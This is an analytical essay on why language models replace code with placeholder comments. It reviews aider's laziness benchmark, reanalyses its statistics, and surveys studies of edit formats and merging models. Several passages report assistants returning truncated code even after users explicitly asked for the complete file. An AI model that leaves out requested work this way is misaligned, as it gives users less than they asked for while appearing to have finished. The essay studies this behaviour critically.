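An accident during Olmo 3's development shows how readily a model reproduces the form of its training text where that form does harm. The developers tried adding sample conversations to a late part of pretraining, including the special markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The resulting model wrote those markers into its own answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to zero, mostly because the scoring program could no longer extract the answers. When the developers used ordinary words instead of special markers for the same layout, the score was 46. They blame the drop on markers that the model had never seen earlier in pretraining, so the case is not a close match for elision comments, which are ordinary text. It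 is still similar in that the output failed when a program had to use it, although a human reader would have skipped over a stray marker and found the answer.

### What post-training could do to the habit

The assistants people use have been through post-training, which could have strengthened, weakened or replaced what they learned in pretraining. There is little direct evidence for what follows, because no published experiment seems to have tracked how models leave out code across the stages of training.

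In the simplest case, the model learns from sample answers to return excerpts when asked to edit code, or to return the complete file if the samples always do, at least for requests that resemble them. Many samples now come from other models. Olmo 3's developers added about six billion tokens of instruction data, all listed as synthetic, and ten billion tokens of synthetic Python to the last stretches of pretraining. A model that abbreviates could pass the habit to a new model through text like this, even if the new model never learned it from programmers. Checking the code for syntax errors would not prevent this, since an elision comment is valid code.

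Training on ratings could make a model more or less likely to leave code out. A rater who compares two replies in a browser may prefer the one that shows only the changed function to the one that includes it among 200 lines, and won't see the problems the omission causes without pasting the code into a project and running it. Another rater may take the placeholder comment as a sign that the assistant hasn't finished. The outcome depends on the raters' instructions and on how they check the code, which the makers of commercial assistants rarely describe in detail.

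Automatically scored tasks are less ambiguous. If a program saves the model's reply as a file and runs tests on it, a reply that leaves out the tested functions fails. Training on many such tasks should strongly discourage leaving out code, but only under similar conditions. It gives the model no reason to write out every line in a chat, where nothing runs the code. A penalty for long replies, which forum users suspected, would counteract this training.

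These possibilities change different numbers in the example. If post-training halves the rate of elision in forum-like replies from 30% to 15% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls from 21.3% to 10.8%. If it instead keeps the 30% rate and halves the probability that the model treats the request as a forum exchange, from 0.7 to 0.35, the overall rate falls to 11.2%. Someone who only counted elision comments could hardly tell the two cases apart. The rest of the reply might distinguish them, because other features of forum answers, such as the explanation before the code and the advice after it, should also become less common in the second case but not in the first.

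Comparing assistants raises the same difficulty. One model may leave out code less often than another because it was trained on fewer forum posts, because its sample answers were more complete, or because its makers scored it on whether its code ran.

### Is it a mistake to leave out code in a chat?

So far the argument has assumed that something goes wrong inside the model. One objection is that the model is applying the convention correctly. In a chat, the reader is a person who usually has the file open, and a short excerpt is quicker to read than 200 lines with one change. Programmers leave out code under these same conditions. On this view, the model has learned both the convention and when to use it, and the person at fault is whoever connected its output to a program that saves files.

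The same people may want all of the code in one reply and only the changed part in another. *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025) describes how researchers used Perplexity, a chat assistant, to rebuild healthcare simulation models in Python. When they asked it to modify code, it replaced parts of classes with comments such as "remaining functions go here". The researchers called this lazy generation and cautiously suggested that it saved the provider money. Their remedies included adding "Show all of the model code" to the request and, at other times, asking for less with "only show the code for these three functions".

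The second remedy also shows that the objection falls short, because two replies can both leave out code the reader already has, yet one can be much easier to merge. The researchers asked for three complete functions, which a person can paste over the old ones. Perplexity had given them classes with some of the methods missing, so a reader has to match old and new code within a class. Naming the missing methods, as the programmers in Ying and Robillard's study usually did, would also have made the gaps easier to fill.

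The objection also doesn't cover people who have explicitly asked for everything, like the ChatGPT user with the pasted script. The convention account can reasonably explain why a model would abbreviate anyway. Explicit demands for the complete file are probably rare on forums, and volunteers may ignore them, so pretraining would give a model few examples of such a demand followed by the full code. The model would have to learn to follow these instructions mostly in post-training. But the cost explanation fits the case just as well, because a model under pressure to keep replies short would also cut a long script despite the request.

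With editing tools, the merit of the objection depends on the prompt. If the tool passes on the user's request without indicating that a program will save the reply, an excerpt is a fair guess at what is needed, and the fault lies with the tool. But when a tool uses the whole-file format, its prompt normally includes an instruction to return the complete file, and may include the reason. A model that still leaves out code has either failed to use this information about the reader or given it too little weight against the other signs that the exchange is a conversation.

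The objection therefore changes what would count as evidence for the convention account's second claim, that models misapply the habit. The test is whether a model leaves out code less often when the prompt makes it clear that a program will save the reply, since a high rate in chat includes some omissions that suit the reader. If the rate falls a long way, the model is responding to the reader much as a programmer would, and the remaining errors come mostly from prompts that don't make clear who or what will read the reply. If the rate barely falls, the model has learned to write placeholder comments without learning when they are safe.

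## What did aider's laziness benchmark find when it switched to diffs?

The claim that diffs make models leave out less code goes back to an experiment from December 2023. Paul Gauthier, who develops aider, changed the format in which GPT-4 Turbo returned its edits and counted how often the model left a comment in place of code. Unlike the forum complaints, the experiment provides a count on a fixed set of tasks. But a program applied the replies in both formats, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo writes differently when a program, rather than a person, will apply its edits.

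### Eighty-nine methods to move

Aider already had a benchmark of 133 Exercism exercises, but most need only a few dozen lines of code, and GPT-4 Turbo typically left code out of two or three. According to Aider's article on the experiment, those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Gauthier therefore looked for refactoring tasks in large files.

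Gauthier used a script to search nine popular open-source Python projects for suitable methods. The script works on the syntax tree that Python builds from each file before running it. Each node in the tree stands for one element of the program, such as an assignment, a comparison or a name. A method had to have at least about 100 nodes, and its class had to be at least twice as large as the method. The method also could not use `self`, the variable through which a method reaches the rest of its object, so that moving it out of the class would take hardly any rewriting. The script found 89 suitable files, and Gauthier made each one a task.

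Each task asks the model to turn one method into a stand-alone function with the same name and to update the calls to it. For a small invented class with a method that works out sales tax, a correct reply in aider's diff format would look like this:

```
--- checkout.py
+++ checkout.py
@@ ... @@
+def vat(price):
+    rate = 0.21
+    return round(price * rate, 2)
+
+
 class Checkout:
@@ ... @@
-    def vat(self, price):
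-        rate = 0.21
-        return round(price * rate, 2)
-
     def total(self, price):
-        return price + self.vat(price)
+        return price + vat(price)
```

The method's body appears twice in the diff, once with plus signs and once with minus signs. It would also appear twice in SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, and neither format includes the rest of the file.

The benchmark therefore tests moved code much more than unchanged code. Gauthier did not report results for the whole-file format on these tasks, so the experiment has little bearing on the best-known complaint, that models return only the changed part when a user asks for a complete file.

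### How the check finds missing code

After each task, a program checks four things:

1. The edited file is valid Python.
2. The method now exists as a function outside the class.
3. The new function has about as many nodes as the old method.
4. The class still exists and has shrunk by about that many nodes.

The third check detects omitted code. Comments produce no nodes, so a comment can't make up for missing code. The ten-line `shipping_cost` function from the shop example has 50 nodes. If a model kept the function's first line and one-line description but replaced the rest with a comment, 5 nodes would remain. If it kept only the first line and the comment, the file would fail the first check, because Python does not accept a function whose body is just a comment.

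The fourth check partly protects the rest of the class, since replacing its other methods with a comment would shrink it too much. Code elsewhere in the file only has to be valid Python. The program never runs the edited code or checks that the model updated the calls, and a function could pass with a line or two missing. Gauthier acknowledges that the checks don't rigorously test the refactoring, but considers them good enough to show that the model essentially cut and pasted the method. He also reports that the results agree well with other signs of laziness, such as new comments that contain dots.

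### Scores and lazy comments

Gauthier ran the tasks with two OpenAI models. A "lazy comment" is his name for an elision comment.

| Model | Score with SEARCH/REPLACE | Score with unified diffs | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 20% | 61% | 12, then 4 with diffs |
| GPT-4 of June 2023 (gpt-4-0613) | 26% | 59% | not reported |

The June model could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and 28% of the files were too large for that, so it could not have scored above 72%. On the files that fitted, its scores work out at about 36% with SEARCH/REPLACE and 82% with diffs. Without a count of lazy comments, nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from the model leaving out less code.

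Gauthier also tested the kind of emotional appeal that users were recommending to one another. The added prompt told the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. Scores fell with both formats. If GPT-4 Turbo adapted its omissions to the reader, the claim about having no hands should have helped, because such a user can't merge an excerpt into a file. But Gauthier gives no figures for these runs and no counts of lazy comments, so the model may have left out less code and failed for other reasons.

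### Most of the gain need not come from less elision

The headline of Aider's article is that GPT-4 Turbo became three times less lazy. Its score also tripled, but the numbers don't support the idea that fewer lazy comments explain the higher score.

When aider switched from SEARCH/REPLACE blocks to diffs, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 89 tasks rose from 20% to 61%, or from about 18 passes to about 54, a gain of 36. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell by 8. Even if all 8 went from failing to passing, the other 28 need a different explanation. Of the roughly 71 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, at most 12 had a lazy comment, so at least 59 failed for some reason other than a lazy comment.

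The count may have missed some elision. If Gauthier got 12 and 4 by searching for new comments containing dots, he would have missed comments without dots, such as "add logic here", and any code the model dropped without a marker. Those replies would still have failed the node check. So elision could account for more than 8 of the extra passes, but it could account for all 36 only if the count missed many omissions.

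This makes the score a poor measure of laziness, although aider has used it as one. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls a later model the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo family based on its score of 34%.

Most of the gain more likely came from fewer editing errors. In these tasks, the upper half of a SEARCH/REPLACE block has to reproduce a long method closely enough for aider to find it, and a copying error can make the edit fail. Unified diffs also have to quote the old method, but aider did a lot to apply them despite such errors.

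### What changed along with the format

Aider's prompt tells the model to leave out line numbers and to write what Gauthier calls high-level diffs, which show the whole old version of a function or similar block, followed by the whole new version. His example renames a variable in a five-line function. An ordinary diff of the change takes eight lines, with old and new lines alternating. The high-level diff takes ten because it repeats the two unchanged lines. This instruction therefore makes the model write more unchanged code than an ordinary diff requires.

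Gauthier thinks the instruction helps because a model is less likely to get confused when it writes two complete versions of the code than when it interleaves them, and because a longer hunk is less likely to match the wrong part of the file. When he removed the instruction to measure its effect, editing errors rose by 30 to 50%. An editing error is a diff that aider can't apply, or one that it applies wrongly, producing invalid code. Aider then asks the model for a corrected diff, but this sometimes fails even after several attempts.

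The program is also tolerant of faulty diffs, and GPT-4 produced many. It omitted plus signs, removed the indentation that all the lines shared, and jumped to another part of the file without starting a new hunk. In the passage it was supposed to quote, it also left out comments, blank lines and sometimes code that it wasn't changing, so an exact search would find no match.

When a hunk doesn't fit, aider compares its old lines with the real file to find new lines that lack a plus sign. It also tries matching by relative indentation, breaks the hunk into smaller overlapping pieces, and varies how many surrounding lines it uses to locate the edit. With all this switched off, editing errors went up ninefold. Gauthier measured that on the Exercism exercises, so it doesn't establish how much of the 61% on the refactoring tasks depends on this flexible matching.

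Both ablations counted editing errors, and Gauthier gives no counts of lazy comments for either. They show that aider's prompt and program did a lot to make diffs usable, which fits the idea that most of the extra passes came from edits that could finally be applied. The instruction to write whole functions could plausibly have discouraged elision too, since it amounts to a request to write code out, but whether it did is unknown.

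The prompt for SEARCH/REPLACE blocks may have included a request for brevity, which could produce some lazy comments by itself. According to its release notes, aider began asking for more concise SEARCH/REPLACE blocks in version 0.17.0 and added unified diffs in version 0.19.0. If that request was still in the prompt during the test, Gauthier was comparing a model he had told to be brief with one he had told to write out whole functions.

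Gauthier favours the explanation that a model asked for diffs behaves as if it were producing "textual data intended to be read by a program". He also chose the format because GPT had seen many examples of it in training. Either the apparent reader or this familiarity could explain the result, but he never changed the apparent reader alone. The layout, the prompt and the program that applied the edits also differed between his two conditions.

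### Is 12 against 4 a real difference?

The rise in the score is far too large to be luck. If the format made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 18 and 54 passes would occur less than once in a million comparisons. The fall in lazy comments is based on much smaller numbers.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge a difference like this. Across the two runs, 16 of the 178 replies had lazy comments. Suppose the format has no effect, so that those 16 could have fallen anywhere among the 178. The test works out how often at least 12 of them would land in the SEARCH/REPLACE run by chance. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the probability is the sum of

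C(89, k) × C(89, 16 − k) / C(178, 16)

for k from 12 to 16, which comes to 0.032. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the usual practice is to double the figure, which gives p = 0.064. That is slightly above 0.05, the conventional limit for calling a result statistically significant. A standard approximation for the size of the effect puts the true reduction anywhere from almost nothing to about ninefold, so "3X" is a very rough estimate.

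Fisher's test treats the runs as independent, but Gauthier used the same 89 tasks in both. A paired test would suit the data better because it uses only the tasks where the outcome changed, but it requires the number of tasks with lazy comments in both runs, which Gauthier did not publish. If all 4 tasks with lazy comments under diffs were also among the earlier 12, then 8 tasks improved, none got worse, and p is 0.008. If there was no overlap, 12 improved, 4 got worse, and p is 0.077. Some overlap seems likely, because a very long method should make lazy comments more likely in either format, so the evidence is probably a little stronger than Fisher's test indicates.

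Chance could also have affected the counts. Earlier runs of aider's Exercism benchmark showed that OpenAI's models gave several different answers to an identical request, even with the randomness setting at zero. Ten repeated runs with one GPT-3.5 model suggested that this hardly affects an overall score out of 133, but it matters more for counts as small as 12 and 4. If one fewer task in the SEARCH/REPLACE run and one more in the diff run had contained a lazy comment, the counts would have been 11 and 5, and Fisher's test would give p = 0.19. Gauthier's article doesn't mention any repeated runs of the refactoring tasks.

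He also tried many alternatives before settling on unified diffs, including function calls, formats with line numbers, variations on aider's existing formats and prompts about diligence. When someone picks the best of many candidates, part of its lead is usually luck, and it does somewhat worse when tested again. That may explain why aider's *Refactoring leaderboard* lists the same model with unified diffs at 50.6% instead of 61%, or 45 tasks instead of 54. The leaderboard run may not be an exact repeat, though, because the diff format changed in versions 0.21.0 and 0.22.0, according to the release notes.

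### Has anyone repeated the result?

Aider has repeated the comparison with newer models, and they scored higher with unified diffs each time. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it intended to be less lazy. According to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, that model also scored lower with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks than with unified diffs. The April 2024 version scored 21.4% with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks and 34.1% with unified diffs, according to the leaderboard.

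The leaderboard also records how often a model used the edit format correctly. The April model did so in 6.8% of tasks with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks and 30.7% with diffs, which is further reason to think that failed edits explain most of the difference in scores. None of these later results includes a count of lazy comments.

No one appears to have independently replicated the drop from 12 to 4. The closest outside work is *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of edit formats that cites aider's result as a reason to think the format matters. The researchers took 1,000 real changes from open-source projects, gave models the old and new versions of each file, and asked for the difference in a particular format. They applied the model's edit to the old file and checked whether the result matched the new one, ignoring blank lines.

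| Model | SEARCH/REPLACE | Standard unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7% | 50% | 44% |

The two larger models did worse with diffs, the opposite of aider's result, and they did worst with the variant closest to aider's diffs. Only the very small GPT-4.1 nano did better with diffs.

This does not refute Gauthier's finding about lazy comments. Glukhov and colleagues did not count such comments, gave their models the finished code, applied the edits strictly, without the repairs that aider makes, and tested later models. But their results make it unlikely that unified diffs are simply easier for language models to write, so aider's higher scores probably depended on its prompt, its repairs and the particular models of the time.

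## Do diffs help because they make omission correct?

According to the channel explanation, models elide less in diffs because a diff lets them leave out unchanged code correctly. But aider's evidence comes from comparing diffs with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, which also let models do this.

### Five explanations and their predictions

If the channel explanation is right, elision comments that stand in for unchanged code should become rarer when a model switches from whole files to any format that needs only the changed parts. Comments that replace moved or new code should stay as common as before, because all these formats still require that code in full.

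Aider's own account, the addressee explanation, is broader. If a model writes more strictly for a program than for a person, it should leave out less code of every kind, including moved and new code, whenever the format looks like input for a program.

A third possible explanation is that models are familiar with the format. GPT models were trained on many unified diffs, which Aider gives as a reason for choosing the format. Familiarity could affect whether a model leaves out code, as well as whether it gets the syntax right. The added lines of a patch end up in a file, so programmers have little reason to write "rest of the code here" among them, and a model that writes as if it were continuing a patch should rarely do so either. This explanation fits the first two claims of the convention account, because the model would be following one human convention in a forum answer and another in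 a patch, whether or not the patch saves it from retyping anything.

Output length could matter too. If a model tends to avoid long replies, for example because its training rewarded brevity, it should omit less of the required code when the format calls for less text.

Finally, aider applies diffs tolerantly and repairs many faulty ones. That should raise the score without changing what the model writes. It could also raise the count of elision comments in the edited files, because a comment gets into a file only if the edit succeeds. Tolerance might reduce elision in one way, by reducing the number of retries. A model that has already written out a long method may abbreviate it when asked to try again.

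| Explanation | Whole file against a partial format, unchanged code | SEARCH/REPLACE against unified diff, moved code |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Less elision in the partial format | No difference |
| Addressee | Less elision if the partial format looks more like input for a program | Less elision with diffs if they look more like input for a program |
| Familiarity | Less elision with diffs, unclear for SEARCH/REPLACE | Less elision with diffs |
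| Shorter output | Less elision if the partial format is much shorter | Little difference |
| Tolerant application | Little or no difference | Little or no difference, but a higher score |

Aider's benchmark supplies data for the right-hand column only.

### Moving a 40-line method

Suppose a 500-line file has a class with a 40-line method. The task is to turn the method into a stand-alone function above the class and update the one place that calls it. Assume that a single line is enough to locate each change.

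| Part of the edit | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the function above the class | 1 line to find, 43 to put in its place | 42 added lines, 1 kept |
| Delete the method | 40 lines to find, none in their place | 40 removed lines |
| Update the call | 1 line to find, 1 in its place | 1 removed line, 1 added |
| File names and markers | 12 lines | 5 lines |
| Total | 98 lines | 90 lines |

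The 43 lines in the first row are the function, two blank lines and the first line of the class, which a SEARCH/REPLACE block has to repeat.

Both formats let the model correctly omit more than 400 unchanged lines. Both also require it to write the method's 40 lines twice, and an elision comment in the method's new place is equally wrong in either format. If diffs helped only by making omission correct, both formats should therefore produce the same number of elision comments, but Gauthier counted them in 12 tasks with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks and 4 with diffs. If that drop was more than chance, something else caused it. The 4 remaining cases also show that models can still elide code inside hunks, where omitting it is incorrect.

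Length doesn't explain the drop either. The diff is 8 lines shorter, but that count doesn't account for aider's instruction to write whole functions instead of minimal changes. If the call is inside a 20-line function and the model follows the instruction exactly, updating the call takes 40 lines of diff instead of 2, and the total rises to 128. GPT-4 Turbo may well have written more text with diffs.

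The channel explanation could still hold if GPT-4 Turbo began leaving out unchanged code only after the switch to diffs, even though the earlier format also allowed it. GPT-3.5 did fail to use a format that allowed omission, putting the entire old file and the entire new file into one block. But Gauthier reported that behaviour for GPT-3.5, not GPT-4 Turbo, and the typical lazy comment he quotes from the refactoring tasks stands for the body of the moved method rather than the rest of the file.

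### Could the apparent reader or a familiar format explain the drop?

A program also reads SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, so the addressee explanation works only if diffs look more like input for a program than the blocks do. Aider's 2023 description of an early version of the block format gives some support for this. Its sample reply opens with a remark to a person, "Here are the changes you requested to demo.py:", and then gives the edit in a fenced block marked as Python. A model trained on chats might well treat that as a conversation with code in it.

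JSON, a strict notation for passing data between programs, should be a good test because nobody writes it as casual advice. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) reports a test in which Gauthier asked four models to return code either in Markdown or inside JSON. The percentages are averages over five runs.

| Model | Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
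| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8% | 57.6% |

None of the models did better with JSON. Gauthier found something similar in 2023 with function calls, an OpenAI feature in which the model returns its answer as JSON. All the models he tried did worse with function calls than when they returned the file as ordinary text.

This is evidence against the general idea that writing for a program makes models more careful. It is weaker evidence about elision, because Gauthier measured whether the code worked. Code is harder to write in JSON because every quotation mark and line break in it must be escaped. A model could leave out less code in JSON and still fail more often because of escaping errors.

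The evidence on familiarity is also indirect. In tests by Glukhov and colleagues, the larger models did better with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks than with unified diffs, the opposite of what we would expect if long exposure to unified diffs made them easier to write. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open code model, on different layouts of the same edits. Each hunk had at least three lines of context, and the program applying the edits located it by its text, as aider does. The copy trained on SEARCH/REPLACE blocks passed 55.9% of the tests on average, compared with 45.1% for the copy trained on the unified-diff layout, which mixes kept, removed and added lines.

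Both copies had been trained on their format before the test, so the result doesn't show what a model without that training would do. It does suggest that seeing many patches in pretraining is not enough to make the mixed layout easy. Cheng and colleagues think the unchanged lines among the edits confuse the model. Aider tells the model to write the complete old version and then the complete new one, which makes a diff more like a SEARCH/REPLACE block and may have avoided much of the difficulty.

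AI developers can also make a format familiar to a model by training the model on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends a patch format called V4A, which the company trained GPT-4.1 on extensively. Instead of line numbers, the model normally gives three lines of code on either side of a change, and adds the name of the class or function if those lines occur more than once in the file. So a model's skill with a format today may have little to do with how often programmers used that format on the web.

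None of these tests counted elision comments, so they can't rule out the version of the familiarity explanation that depends on genre. A model might make more syntax errors in a diff than in a SEARCH/REPLACE block and still be less likely to write "include original method body" among the added lines. The genre version and the addressee explanation both fit the drop from 12 to 4. To tell them apart, someone would have to test a format that is obviously meant for a program but that the model has never seen, which shouldn't help if the familiarity explanation is right.

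### Whole files against partial formats

The channel explanation depends on whether the predictions in the left-hand column of the table are correct. One way to test them is to give a model long files that need small changes, ask for the whole file in one condition and a partial format in the other, and count the elision comments that stand for unchanged code. Nobody appears to have made this count.

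Aider's 2023 comparison of formats comes close to testing this, because it includes both whole files and an early form of SEARCH/REPLACE block. GPT-4 got similar results with the two. GPT-3.5 did better with whole files. On the first attempt, its February version solved 46% of the exercises with whole files and 30% with blocks, and its June version solved 39% and about 19%. Gauthier did not report elision. The Exercism exercises also start from stubs, so there is hardly any finished code to leave unchanged, and the resulting files are short. GPT-4's similar scores show only that elision was not common enough to lower its results noticeably on such files.

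Two projects compared the formats with newer models. *Cascaded Code Editing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a later aider benchmark of 225 exercises in several languages, in which a model gets a second try after seeing the errors from the first. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower task. It gave models a file and a snippet with the desired change, and checked whether each format produced the right merged file. The 1,637 test files came from real projects.

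| Test and model | Whole file | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises (Wang and colleagues), DeepSeek-V3 | 56.0% | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Exercises (Wang and colleagues), DeepSeek-R1 | 67.6% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| Merging (Jiang and colleagues), DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.6% | 74.9% | 56.0% |
| Merging (Jiang and colleagues), GLM-5 | 92.1% | 90.5% | 64.9% |
| Merging (Jiang and colleagues), Qwen3.5-397B | 94.8% | 86.6% | 64.4% |

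Whole files scored highest in every row and unified diffs lowest. The low figures for diffs in the merging test are partly due to the kind of diff Jiang and colleagues used. The failures they found included malformed headers and wrong line numbers, which aider avoids by leaving the numbers out. They also gave each model only one attempt, while coding tools usually let a model retry a failed replacement.

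Even without a count of elision comments, the whole-file scores put an upper limit on how often a model elided code. If a model replaces unchanged code with a comment, the merged file is wrong and the reply fails. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 8.4% of the files, so it elided code in at most that share. Jiang and colleagues grouped leftover placeholders with cut-off replies and other invalid output, and this category made up 10.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors, or about 14 of the 1,637 files (0.9%). The snippets contained comments such as "... existing code ...", which the model could easily have copied.

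So there was very little elision for a partial format to remove. The result might not carry over to ordinary requests, because the task told the model exactly what a placeholder meant and what to do with it. The researchers had also discarded files on which DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other large models failed at least five of six attempts, some of which could have provoked elision. DeepSeek-V3.2 still had difficulty with very long files, getting 58.8% right on 51 inputs of more than 32,000 tokens. Jiang and colleagues say that models often cut their output short at that length. This may be a different kind of omission, with no comment to mark it, like the shrinking output that Mitra and colleagues saw with larger C and C++ files.

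### Do partial formats save much output?

A SEARCH/REPLACE block that replaces *k* lines with *k* new ones, and includes *c* surrounding lines to locate the change, contains roughly 2(*k* + *c*) lines of code. It is shorter than a file of *N* lines only if *k* + *c* is less than half of *N*. The block for the postage rule in `orders.py` has 4 lines, while the whole file has 200. In a short exercise where most of the code changes, the block can be longer than the file.

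Wang and colleagues call this overhead the "Context Tax". On their exercises, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 357,100 tokens in total with whole files, 352,500 with search and replace, and 381,200 with unified diffs. Jiang and colleagues used longer files in their merging test, where a newer DeepSeek model averaged 3,684 tokens for a whole file, 926 for search and replace, and 462 for a diff.

Whole files had the best results in the merging test even though they were eight times as long as diffs, so a tendency to avoid long replies probably wasn't a strong influence on these models. It may still have been a weaker one. OpenAI warns that GPT-4.1 occasionally resisted "producing very long, repetitive outputs", such as an analysis of each of hundreds of items, and advises developers to insist on the full output or break up the task. OpenAI's example isn't about code, but retyping an unchanged file is also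 long and repetitive.

Cheng and colleagues described a block-based diff format to three large models, gave one example, and asked them to use either that format or the complete code, whichever took fewer tokens. GPT-5 picked the shorter option 56.5% of the time. In another 24.2% of cases, the length of its choice differed from that of the shorter option by more than half. This might show only that models estimate length badly, but it doesn't look like a dependable preference for short output.

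The length and channel explanations predict almost the same thing for unchanged code, because leaving it out of a diff is correct and also makes the reply shorter. New code would distinguish the two. No format lets a model correctly leave out a function that doesn't exist yet, so the channel explanation predicts that the format won't affect how often a model writes "add refund logic here". If length is the cause, such placeholders should become more common as the requested code gets longer, whatever the format.

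*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. On 210 editing requests, search and replacement, a partial format, succeeded 23.3% of the time, and whole-file rewriting succeeded 11.4% of the time. The training also differed between the two, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

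A more controlled test in the same work shows that having to rewrite correct code can cause failures. Tao and colleagues marked the exact regions that needed changing and had a model fill them in, which worked for 25.4% of requests with several separate changes. When they made each region one line wider, the model could still change everything it needed to, but it also had to reproduce a little unchanged code, and success fell to 7.7%. These failures weren't necessarily elisions, and the models work differently from GPT-4. But the result shows that partial formats have a benefit unrelated to human habits, because a model can't introduce errors into code it doesn't rewrite.

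### Is complete code more natural than a fragment?

Cheng and colleagues argue that complete code is the natural output for a language model because pretraining consists largely of well-formed code, and that the disjointed pieces in a diff are unnatural. This is nearly the reverse of the convention account, in which models learned to show fragments. They base their argument on how well models learned different formats. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training on each format. In the last four rows, the program finds the old code by its text.

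| What the model returns | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff with line numbers, best variant | 37.7% |
| Smallest passage that is unique in the file | 45.7% |
| Passage with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Whole blocks, such as a loop or a condition | 56.0% |
| Whole functions | 57.3% |

Much of the loss with conventional diffs comes from line numbers. Scores also rise as the pieces of code become more complete, and whole functions do as well as the complete code. With a 14-billion-parameter model, whole functions scored slightly higher, at 64.9% compared with 63.9% for the complete code.

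This fits poorly with a strong version of the convention account, in which a model is generally more likely to omit code than write it. Such a model should do well with partial formats, and best with the shortest ones. This is less of a problem for the version in which omission depends on genre, since a model can write complete code in a source file and an excerpt in a forum answer. Cheng and colleagues' training examples would also have taught the model to return complete code, even if it had tended towards excerpts before.

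The fragments also differ from the ones people write. Someone answering a question about `orders.py` would probably show the whole of `shipping_cost`, because the reader can understand it and paste it over the old version. Few people would show only the function's last three lines without indicating where they belong. The most successful partial format in the table is also the closest to the whole-function excerpt a person would probably write. This is compatible with the convention account but hardly proves it, since source files also consist of whole functions.

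"Natural" here means that a trained model got good results. Cheng and colleagues did not measure what a model writes when nobody prescribes a format, which is the situation that first led to complaints about omitted code. Their test programs were also short, averaging 318 tokens in the benchmark with the longest code and about 100 or fewer in the others. People would rarely abbreviate programs this short, so a model that had learned the human habit perfectly would write them out too.

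### Making the placeholder part of the format

Some developers instead use the elision comment as an instruction. A large model writes a sketch of the change and marks the code it leaves out with comments such as "... existing code ...". A smaller model then receives the sketch and the old file and writes out the complete new file. Sweep's developers tried to merge the two with fixed rules and failed. A second language model can use the meaning of the code to decide what a comment stands for. Jiang and colleagues cite the Instant Apply feature of the code editor Cursor among the industrial work on applying edits, and built their own merging model, aiXapply, for the aiXcoder coding assistant.

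Their rules remove much of the ambiguity in human elision. A placeholder means that the model must copy the corresponding code exactly. A gap without one means deletion. In this sketch, the existing lines between the two calls stay:

```python
def place_order(order):
    check_stock(order)
    # ... existing code ...
    send_receipt(order)
```

If the large model leaves out the comment, the same sketch means that those lines should be deleted. The merging model should also refuse the edit unless the visible code matches exactly one place in the file. A programmer reading a forum answer would use common sense to work out which lines to keep and where the new code goes.

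To train aiXapply, Jiang and colleagues had language models turn real code changes into pairs of sketches and complete files. Another model checked whether each sketch accounted for every difference between the old and new file, and rejected 2,960 of 24,460 examples (12.1%). Some of these may have been rejected because the complete file was faulty, not the sketch, but the figure suggests that models don't always produce a clear sketch even when that is their only task.

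The base model, Qwen3-4B, merged 65.1% of the test files correctly before this training and 94.4% after it. Changing the wording of the placeholders made little difference. The trained model merged 94.4% of the Python files correctly with varied placeholders and 93.3% with the standard ones, so it had evidently learned what a placeholder means and not just one phrase. Its remaining errors were mostly unwanted changes elsewhere in the file and partly applied edits. On the very long inputs, its accuracy fell to 84.3%, and 87.5% of its errors were unwanted changes outside the requested edit.

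The company put a second version of the model, trained with reinforcement learning, into its product. On 100 real development tasks, testers accepted 91 of its merges and 88 of those by GLM-5, the much larger model that had written the sketches. The average merge time fell from 50 seconds to under 2. Users see the result as a diff before they accept it, so they still have a chance to catch the roughly one merge in eleven that goes wrong.

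Wang and colleagues tested the same division of labour with sketches that leave out unchanged code. The sketches averaged 294 tokens for files of 3,230 tokens. Merging was harder in their tests, particularly for real changes, which they had selected to contain at least ten hunks. Without training for this task, a 14-billion-parameter model reproduced the correct file exactly in 40.2% of these cases, and the smallest model in none. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to between 66% and 67%.

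On the 225 exercises, sketches helped one large model but not the other. DeepSeek-R1 solved 67.6% when it wrote whole files and 75.1% when it wrote sketches for a trained 14-billion-parameter model to merge. DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.0% to 54.2%. If the channel explanation is right, sketches should help, because they let the large model omit unchanged code as freely as a person in a forum does. But Wang and colleagues did not count elision comments in the whole-file replies, so DeepSeek-R1's gain could have other causes, including corrections by the second model.

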